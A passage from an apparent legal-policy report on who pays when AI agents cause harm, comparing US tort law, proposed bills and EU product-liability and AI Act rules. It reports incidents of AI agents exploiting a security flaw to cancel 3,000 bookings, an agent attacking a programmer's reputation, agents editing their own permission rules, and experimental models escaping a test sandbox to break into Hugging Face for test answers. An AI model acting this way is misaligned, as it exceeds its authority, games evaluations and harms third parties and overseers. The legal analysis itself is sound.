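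One can support a duty to cut off access after a complaint without wanting providers to monitor everyone's traffic. Suppose the booking service reports the problem after 200 cancellations, and the provider suspends the account by the 500th. The suspension saves the other 2,500 bookings, worth about $333,000 at $133 each. Ferguson's position in the Rytr case is compatible with this duty, since he would hold a provider liable once it has reason to know that a customer is breaking the law. He would probably reject a general duty to search for offenders.

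A provider that lets people download its model can do little beyond design and warnings, because it never sees the traffic and has no account to close. Only strict liability would make such a provider pay for harm it could not have prevented with reasonable care.

### The model as a component

A duty of safe design resembles product liability, and American courts already have a rule for companies that sell parts. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose summaries many courts follow, sets it out in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the component into the finished product and the combination made the product defective.

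A company that sells a valve without defects is not liable when a customer installs it in a badly designed boiler. The customer knows what the boiler is for, and the valve would be much more expensive if its maker had to study every boiler. The provider of a general-purpose model would likewise argue that it sold text by the token and that somebody else connected that text to 40 agents and a booking site.

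The second part of the component-parts rule could have the odd result of giving providers the least responsibility for the customers they help least. A provider that helps a large business design its agents, or supplies the agent framework as well as the model, helps make the finished product, while a provider that sells API access to an anonymous OpenClaw user and asks no questions does not.

The booking service would do better to argue that the model itself was defective. An inclination to exploit security flaws would be dangerous in almost any agent, as a cracked valve would be in almost any boiler. The provider would reply that customers pay for persistence, and that the same persistence that led to the cancelled bookings also helps agents get around harmless obstacles. Many states require a claimant alleging a design defect to show a reasonable alternative design. A competing model that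 was equally useful but stopped to ask would be excellent evidence of one.

A court would first have to accept that a model is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on this question. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its characters at length. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

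Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, and the judge had to assume at that stage that this was true. The allegations never went to trial because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The law firm Anderson Kill groups *Garcia* with *Raine v. OpenAI* in California and *Peralta v. Character Technologies* in Colorado as tests of whether a chatbot is a product.

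These cases concern the deaths of young people who used a company's own chatbot, whereas the booking service lost money through an agent that a customer built. Even a court that called the model a defective product might dismiss the claim, because American product liability normally covers injury and damage to other property, not financial loss alone. The *Garcia* distinction between design and expression would be less of an obstacle, since a cancellation request is hard to describe as an idea. New EU product-liability rules expressly include software, but American claimants still have to argue state by state that software is a product.

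### The case for strict liability

Even if 1,000 companies were all careful, they would still be expected to cause one $400,000 loss a year between them, and strict liability would make the provider pay for it. That comes to $400 a year per company, or 2.2% of an $18,000 API bill. If the provider raised all its prices by that percentage, a hobbyist who spends $240 a year would pay about $5 more.

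Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the most prominent academic supporter of this approach. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed treating the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers blasting with explosives. He worries that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

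Strict liability also gives providers a reason to invent safeguards. In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify a precaution that a reasonable provider would already have taken. A provider that matches its competitors' safety practices has a good defence, even if all of them could do much better. Under strict liability, a provider has to pay for every loss, so it gains from any new method that prevents losses for less than they would cost. This argument is persuasive for a technology whose safety methods are still immature.

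Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who doubts that hacking law applies to AI agents, also wants Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he told the same Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. The two positions are consistent if one thinks judges can handle cases until Congress acts, but more slowly and with less certain results.

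Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

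The traditional American test supports his prediction. Courts consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. Most of these factors count against blasting in a city, but an agent that books gym classes is useful, increasingly common and rarely physically dangerous.

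The Future of Life Institute tries to address this problem in a model state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). Its findings describe the activity as developing and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies do, rather than using agents, which is widespread. They also state that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, and that victims and deployers could neither absorb nor insure against the largest losses. But the act would apply only to catastrophic harm, so a $400,000 loss to one booking service or an attack on one programmer's reputation would be far too small to qualify.

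The institute also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness because the evidence is inside a few laboratories. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks this difficulty is real but smaller than it looks. If a self-driving car runs a red light, Lior told Axios, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. A court might similarly infer that something was wrong with an agent that cancelled 3,000 strangers' bookings. The court would find it harder to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the company's instruction file.

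Lior says that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This view is about who should pay most, and it does not require strict liability. Someone could agree with both Lior and Calo if they expected courts to find the labs negligent more often than their customers.

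One objection to strict liability is that providers do not receive all the benefits their models produce. Ramakrishnan treats these "externalized benefits" as significant in deciding whether developers should pay for misuse. A hobbyist might pay a provider $240 a year for an agent that fixes bugs in free software. If the fixes are worth $5,000 a year to strangers and the agent causes $1,000 a year in expected harm, society gains $4,000 before costs. But a provider that had to pay the $1,000 would lose money and might refuse the customer. The objection is serious for hobbyists who give their work away but weak for a startup that keeps the profits, since the provider can charge the startup more.

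### What legislators have proposed

The question of who pays has become more urgent in Washington because the White House prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is a stronger position than Ferguson's, which starts with the person who uses the tool. But Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks were defending existing liability law, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law establishes who is responsible.

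Several members of Congress want to settle this question by statute, though none of the proposals below was law in early December 2026. The oldest is the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill. It would let people sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect present when the system was deployed, according to the law firms Barnes & Thornburg and Leake & Andersson. A developer could be liable for such an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

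Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill about hacking by agents. Hawley said in September that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes it as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness would be much harder for the booking service to prove, because it would normally have to show that the provider knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. A failure to set reasonable limits is closer to ordinary negligence.

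Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Existing law serves people without a contract worst, so this proposal fits the booking case better than bills written around a chatbot's users.

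The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The draft's effect on small operators would depend on whether "unintended" means unintended by the developer or by the customer. Neither the company nor the provider intended the cancellations in the booking case, so the provider would probably be liable. In Melbourne, Andrew may have asked to move to the top of the waiting list, and the provider could argue that the removal served a goal its customer intended. That argument would fail if only the developer's intentions counted, and the provider would then be liable for most of what customers did.

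A bill meant to make providers pay also has to deal with the indemnities in their existing contracts. Otherwise, if the booking service collected $400,000 from the provider, the provider could use its indemnity to recover the money from the company or, worse, from a hobbyist with savings, who could lose their house. The AI LEAD Act has a separate title on "unconscionable" limits on liability. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability proposal would exempt deployers and void indemnities that developers force on them.

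The opposite approach is to protect providers that follow good procedures. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this the "carrot": companies get immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it published its safety protocol and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. That could encourage openness, but people harmed by a merely careless developer would bear the loss themselves.

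### Cases in which the provider ran the system

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the state's Superior Court in San Francisco. The case follows a July intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

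The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. California's law on frontier models was less useful because it only requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes this kind of test.

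Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld details from investigators. In the complaint, he rejects the idea of a rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

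California wants an order to end the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, according to the complaint's title. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 per violation and go to the government, not to Hugging Face. So even a complete victory would not compensate a victim as a negligence award would.

OpenAI had not responded when Johnson (2026) reported the filing that day in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. In its account of the intrusion, which KQED quotes, OpenAI wrote that the incident pointed to a need for better alignment, stronger protections during evaluations and more monitoring of internal tests. This was an admission that its safeguards could improve, but not that they were unreasonable when the test began.

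OpenAI trained the models, chose the task, switched off the filters and ran the test, so it was the agents' operator as well as the model provider. Someone who thinks only operators should answer for agents would hold OpenAI responsible, as would someone who thinks providers should. A judgment for California would therefore not decide whether OpenAI must answer for a customer's agents.

The case could still affect people harmed by customers indirectly. If the court finds that OpenAI knew its models might attack outside systems, a later claimant could cite the same evidence to show that such harm was foreseeable. California courts have also applied public nuisance to companies whose products caused harm in other people's hands. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held paint companies responsible for lead hazards in older homes, although customers had applied the paint. But the companies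 had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Selling a general-purpose model to someone who misuses it is very different, unless the provider advertises the model for unattended work that the provider knows is unsafe.

In June 2026, a German court ruled against Google over false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected both arguments and held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling helps people defamed by AI, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes did not protect the company that published the text.

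Google trained the model, designed the search page and published the summaries under its own name. If an operator publishes a Gemini model's text on a blog, the same reasoning would make the operator responsible, because the blog expresses the operator's activity. Schneier similarly argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The ruling therefore supports provider liability less than its result suggests, and it might have hurt MJ Rathbun's operator more than any company whose model wrote the post.

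PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, pleads strict liability as well as negligence and public nuisance. This suit also concerns a service that OpenAI runs. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

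### Uses that the provider could not foresee

A provider sells the same model to a bank, a novelist and a teenager with an OpenClaw installation, and it cannot list what they will do with it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce relied on this point in concluding that general-purpose developers are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. This point is a good reason not to expect a provider to anticipate one company's plan to run 40 agents on a booking site.

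It is a much weaker reason to excuse a provider for a trait its model shows across many uses. Negligence normally requires foresight only of the kind of harm, so the provider need not have heard of the booking service. It is enough that the provider knew that its model sometimes gets past an obstacle by exploiting a security flaw, and that customers give the model access to websites. Both facts have been public since the incidents of 2026.

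Self-modification makes models harder for providers to test. A provider tests its model with instructions it has chosen, while a customer's agents may be following a shared file that they have been rewriting for weeks. The provider could not test that particular file, but it knows that frameworks let agents edit their instructions, and it can test how a model behaves after hundreds of sample edits. A court could reasonably expect a provider that sells a model for agents to run such tests, though not to catch every failure.

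The case is different when a customer does wrong deliberately. If the founders had ordered the cancellations to ruin a competitor, most people would blame the founders, and would blame the provider only if it had ignored obvious warning signs or built a model that helps with plainly criminal requests. A strict liability law with no exception for such customers would make the provider pay for the harm their crimes cause. That might still be worthwhile if the provider could screen customers cheaply, but it would demand much more of the provider than liability for its model's own faulty behavior.

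Strict liability also needs a limit for cases where nobody has done anything wrong. If providers were liable whenever a model's actions caused a loss, the provider would owe $400,000 even in the price-comparison example, where the booking service's own bug deleted the reservations. Legislators could avoid this by covering only conduct that would be wrongful if a person did it. Such conduct is close to the problem that worries Weil. Knowingly cancelling 3,000 strangers' bookings through a security flaw is very probably a crime, while opening a public web page is not.

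## The view that duties should follow control and modification

Many European lawyers and regulators would make each party responsible for what it controls, because a model provider cannot test an instruction file that a customer's agents have been rewriting for weeks, and the customer cannot retrain the provider's model. Anyone who changes a system enough to alter its risks would also take over its maker's duties.

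### Why control is an attractive test

The principle is older than software. A van's manufacturer is responsible for the brakes, but if a garage later mounts a crane on the roof and the van tips over, the garage is responsible because the manufacturer neither planned nor tested that use. This lets the manufacturer sell vans to people who want to adapt them without guaranteeing every adaptation, and the garage knows before it starts that it has to do the safety checks.

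In the booking case, the provider trained a model that would use a security flaw. The framework developer let new skills take effect without approval. The company chose which websites its agents could reach and set no limit on cancellations. Each could have reduced the risk by changing something it controlled, so a claim against one would not excuse the others. Calabresi's method, by contrast, might impose a duty only on the least-cost avoider.

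Reed and colleagues support a version of this view. They would divide responsibility according to each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", while the organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. They also explain why agents make this division difficult. The user chooses the goal, but the agent chooses the means, and in the booking case the means caused the damage. The founders could have restricted the agents' access, but they did not control what the agents did with it from minute to minute.

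### Software in the new Product Liability Directive

European law is the most developed example of this approach. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that predates most consumer software. It covers products that reach the market, or first go into commercial use, after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 law still covers earlier products. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May.

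Liability under the directive is strict, but the claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a provider does not avoid liability just by telling customers that its model sometimes exploits security flaws.

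Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud, so a model rented through an API very probably qualifies. Information and "mere source code" do not count. An agent's instruction file is hard to classify because it is plain English text that works much like a program. A court would probably avoid classifying the file by asking whether the running system, including the file, was safe.

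The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that assembles 40 agents and runs them in its business can therefore be a manufacturer without selling anything. The makers of a defective component and of the finished product are both liable, and the injured person can collect full compensation from either. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by the finished product's manufacturer. A model provider would rely on that defence whenever a customer's instruction file looked reckless.

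No contract can limit what the injured person may claim, although the provider could still try to recover what it paid from the operator under an indemnity. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. American model providers already need a European representative under the AI Act, so a victim in Lisbon might not have to sue in California.

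The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. The European Parliament and Council presumed that non-profit organisations normally meet this condition, which would probably protect the OpenClaw foundation. A large donation from OpenAI would not obviously change that, but charging users or collecting their personal data for most purposes other than security would. A business that builds free software into its own commercial product is also responsible for the free part, so the startup could not blame OpenClaw's default settings.

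### The losses that count

Only a human being, not a company, can be an injured person under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Someone who can restore their files from a backup at no cost has not necessarily suffered a loss. Neither purely financial loss nor a breach of privacy is enough on its own for a claim.

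A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent.

None of the three incidents described earlier would clearly have produced a claim, even if they had happened in the EU after the new rules began. PocketOS is a company and lost business data. The Melbourne gym-goer lost a place on a waiting list. Shambaugh is a person, but the directive does not cover reputational damage, so he would have needed a doctor to certify a psychological injury. The directive suits accidents with household robots much better than the ordinary work of a hobbyist's agents.

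### Help with proof

For a loss that does count, the directive makes a claim much easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

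If technical complexity would make a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant can try to prove otherwise. In a claim about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard.

If a family's photographs disappeared after an agent gained access to their cloud storage, the family could ask for the logs, point to the deletion as an obvious malfunction, and leave the manufacturer to produce a better explanation. They would not need to find the line in the agent's memory that led to the deletion. A manufacturer whose agents had overwritten the logs would be in a weak position.

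### Slow adoption by member states

A directive binds governments, which have to turn it into national law. A private person generally cannot rely on it directly against a company. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished with less than four months to go. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

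Several drafts were due for adoption in the autumn, so more states have probably finished since. Sweden will be late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a new product liability law on 19 November, which under the proposal would take effect on 1 January 2027.

The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive forbids states to be stricter or more lenient except where it gives them a choice. One exception covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Manufacturers normally have a defence for such defects, but Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. A provider surprised by a new kind of agent failure would therefore be worse off in Finland than in Germany.

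### Roles in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm before it happens, and divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, so the term covers more than model providers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

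The Act applies the control principle to agents, although it has no separate category for them. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, though its thinking about them is "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on somebody else's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The company that trained the model has duties for the model, and whoever built the agent has duties for the system around it.

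Most of the duties for systems apply only to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams, deciding on credit or running critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Booking appointments is not on the high-risk list, so the rules on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight would not apply to the 40 agents. Their maker would mainly have to ensure that people who deal with an agent know it is an AI. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

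The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as machinery, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the law postponing them entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

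The delay also affects compensation. Under the new directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but the delayed rules do not apply until December 2027. Until then, someone harmed by a high-risk agent will often have to show in another way that it was defective.

### How a modifier becomes a provider

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how someone who changes another company's AI system can become its provider. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series supported by Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, all of which build or use such systems.

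One route is a substantial modification of a system that is already high-risk. The change must not have been foreseen in the original safety assessment, and it must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alter the purpose for which the system passed that assessment. Schnurr lists revised prompts, new tools and other changes to the software around a model among the changes that may alter a system's risks, so editing a prompt can be enough.

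The other route is to give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the startup told its 40 agents to rank job applicants instead of making bookings, it would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it changed no code. A two-person company would then owe the full set of duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. An equally careless company whose agents cancel strangers' hotel rooms would owe almost none of them. This is because the Act classifies systems by purpose, which is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do while pursuing it.

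Under the directive on liability, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into commercial use, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where safety law sets no threshold for substantial modification, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Ordinary repairs don't count as substantial modifications. The new manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

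### The compute threshold for changing a model

Companies that make general-purpose models must give developers who build AI systems on them documentation about what the models can do and where their limits are. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model is among the most advanced. Makers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

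None of this requires a provider to watch what a particular customer does with 40 agents. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the AI Office, which handles this for the Commission, has since asked companies for information about their safety practices. The booking service could not use the AI Act to collect damages from a model provider.

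A customer who modifies a general-purpose model can take on its maker's duties, but only if the change is very large. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the customer cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of a fixed number instead. For the most advanced models, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a third of 10²⁵.

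A small company will fall far short of this. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token of text. Suppose the startup retrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels.

- Computing used: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations
- Threshold: 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 500,000 times as many

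Editing a prompt, a memory file or a tool involves no training, so it adds nothing to the count of training compute. An agent could rewrite its instructions every minute for a year and its operator would still not become the provider of the model. This is sensible for the model itself, which has not changed, and someone who edits a text file could hardly document how OpenAI trained it. The same edit can still matter for the system built around the model, because the amount of computing is irrelevant there.

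The European Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first, and said it might revise the figure as technology changes. The guidelines are not binding and do not apply to liability law. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that even a customer who passed the threshold would have duties only for the modification, not for everything the original developer did.

### The booking case under European rules

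If everyone in the booking case is in the EU and all the software reached the market after the new rules took effect, the result depends on whether the operator is a hobbyist running the agents for private reasons or the two-person startup.

The hobbyist has almost no duties or liability under either law. The agents have not gone into commercial use, so the hobbyist has a defence under the directive, and the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from a deployer's duties. That exclusion does not expressly cover people who build their own systems, so a hobbyist might technically count as a provider. This would rarely matter, because most of a provider's duties apply only to high-risk uses. Andrew's gym bookings would clearly be personal use. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably qualify too, though the agent's work went to a library that businesses use.

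The startup is a manufacturer under the directive because it built a system and runs it commercially. Under the AI Act it is both provider and deployer, but the Act attaches few duties to its system.

The booking service can claim nothing under the directive in either case. It is a company, its records are professional data, and the $400,000 is probably a purely financial loss, any one of which would bar a claim. Its 3,000 customers are individuals, but they cannot claim either, because a cancelled reservation is also a financial loss. The directive lets someone who has compensated an injured person take over that person's claim, but the customers have no claim for the booking service to take over.

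If the agents had deleted the private photographs of 3,000 people instead of cancelling bookings, and each person had spent $133 trying to recover them, the total would still be about $400,000, but each person would have a legal claim. They could sue the startup and, if the model itself was defective, the model provider, which could have to pay the full amount. If a hobbyist had run the agents, the provider would be the only realistic defendant under the directive.

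| | Hobbyist | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Is the operator liable as a manufacturer? | No, because the use is not commercial | Yes, if its system was defective |
| Operator's role under the AI Act | Outside the deployer's duties | Provider and deployer of a system that is not high-risk |
| OpenClaw foundation | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| Booking service's claim under the directive | None | None |
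| Claim by people whose photographs were deleted | Against the model provider, if its model was defective | Against the startup, and the model provider if its model was defective |

The booking service would have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place. German law generally does not compensate a purely financial loss caused by carelessness, although it protects an established business against some direct interference. French law is more generous and has no general rule against such claims.

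France also has an old doctrine close to the control principle, under which a person who has the use, direction and control of a thing is strictly liable for the harm it does. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the highest French civil court distinguished control of a thing's internal structure, which can remain with the manufacturer, from control of its behaviour, which passes to the person handling it. That division would fit a model provider and an operator rather well, but it is unsettled whether software is a "thing" under this doctrine.

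### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants like the booking service by making carelessness claims under national law easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's output. The directive would not have created a right to compensation for financial loss where national law gave none, so a German booking service might still have lost its case. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

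The incidents of 2026 revived the argument. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in a European Parliament debate on 22 October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which everyone would blame on the manufacturer. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin, according to Jahangir.

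Both sides missed part of the problem. The new directive already covers both the charger and software when someone is hurt or loses personal property, but it provides no remedy for businesses or for lost money. Regulators can fine a careless developer under the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the booking service.

Singapore has relied on guidance instead. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and divide responsibilities clearly among staff and suppliers. The framework is voluntary and gives outsiders harmed by an agent no new right to compensation. Much of its advice would still suit a two-person startup, and a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful operator does.

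### When the agent makes the change

The European directive transfers a manufacturer's duties to "any natural or legal person that substantially modifies a product", and an AI agent is neither kind of person. Suppose the startup buys a finished booking agent from a commercial vendor and never reads the edits the agent makes to its own instructions. After six weeks of these edits, the agent no longer checks whether it has permission to cancel something.

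A court could treat the agent's edits as the startup's own, because the agent ran on the startup's account, with its permission and for its benefit. A company that leaves a machine running is normally responsible for its settings. This rule is simple and gives the startup a reason to lock the file. But it could make a beginner the legal manufacturer of a complicated product for leaving a default setting on. The startup would also have much less control over the result than the garage has over its crane.

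The alternative is to hold the vendor responsible because it designed the agent to change. The directive strongly supports this, stating in its preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" for the harm. The preamble also treats an AI system's continuous learning as a possible substantial modification, so the legislators foresaw changes that no human makes. A vendor that authorises a modification, or keeps the ability to send updates, still legally controls the product, so it cannot argue that the defect appeared only after the sale.

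That works well for a commercial vendor but badly for OpenClaw. OpenClaw's developers have authorised self-modification more plainly than most, but they are probably exempt because the software is free. A startup that builds its agents with OpenClaw becomes the manufacturer of the whole system, so it is responsible for the edits, whoever made them. When a hobbyist runs the agent, the framework is exempt, the hobbyist is not acting commercially, and the model provider can blame the edited file. Someone whose photographs the agent deleted might then have no claim against anyone under the directive.

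A model provider can argue more convincingly than a vendor that it did not authorise the edits. The European Parliament and Council made clear that a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible. A provider that sells only API access has arguably done no more than that, but one that also supplies the agent framework with self-editing switched on has gone well beyond it.

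Developers could also avoid the question of who authored a change by setting limits in advance. Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the original assessment foresaw them. A vendor might let an agent edit its search terms and schedule but use separate software to block changes to its permission rules. An edit outside those limits would then be a failure of the vendor's design.

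This works only if somebody can tell what changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. For a hiring agent, this amounts to a ban on unrecorded self-modification. The conclusion has no direct effect on a booking agent, because the Act does not require such a system to be assessed, so there is no approved version to compare it with. Schnurr sees the same difficulty with general-purpose systems as a whole. The Act's test for a change of purpose is also written for cases where somebody chose the new purpose. An office assistant that started ranking job applicants while tidying an inbox would have acquired a high-risk purpose that nobody chose.

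A swarm can also become more dangerous even when each system in it passes the modification test on its own. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use that score to advise on anaesthetic and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first system's maker improves its accuracy in a routine update, the alarm system receives scores unlike those its own maker tested it with, and may perform worse although nobody changed it.

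The 40 booking agents are connected even more closely, because they share one instruction file that any of them can rewrite. An edit that is harmless for the agent that made it could change what the other 39 do. Under a test based on control, the duties would fall on the startup because it connected them, and only it could have given each agent its own file or stopped one agent from instructing the rest. Neither European law requires the startup to have more than $30,000.

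## The view that agents must first be traceable and insured

A rule about who is liable doesn't help a victim who cannot find the operator or collect from them. Scott Shambaugh had nobody to sue because MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous. The booking service knows which company to sue, but that company has only $30,000. Some people therefore want agents to be traceable and their operators to be able to pay before anyone argues about fault.

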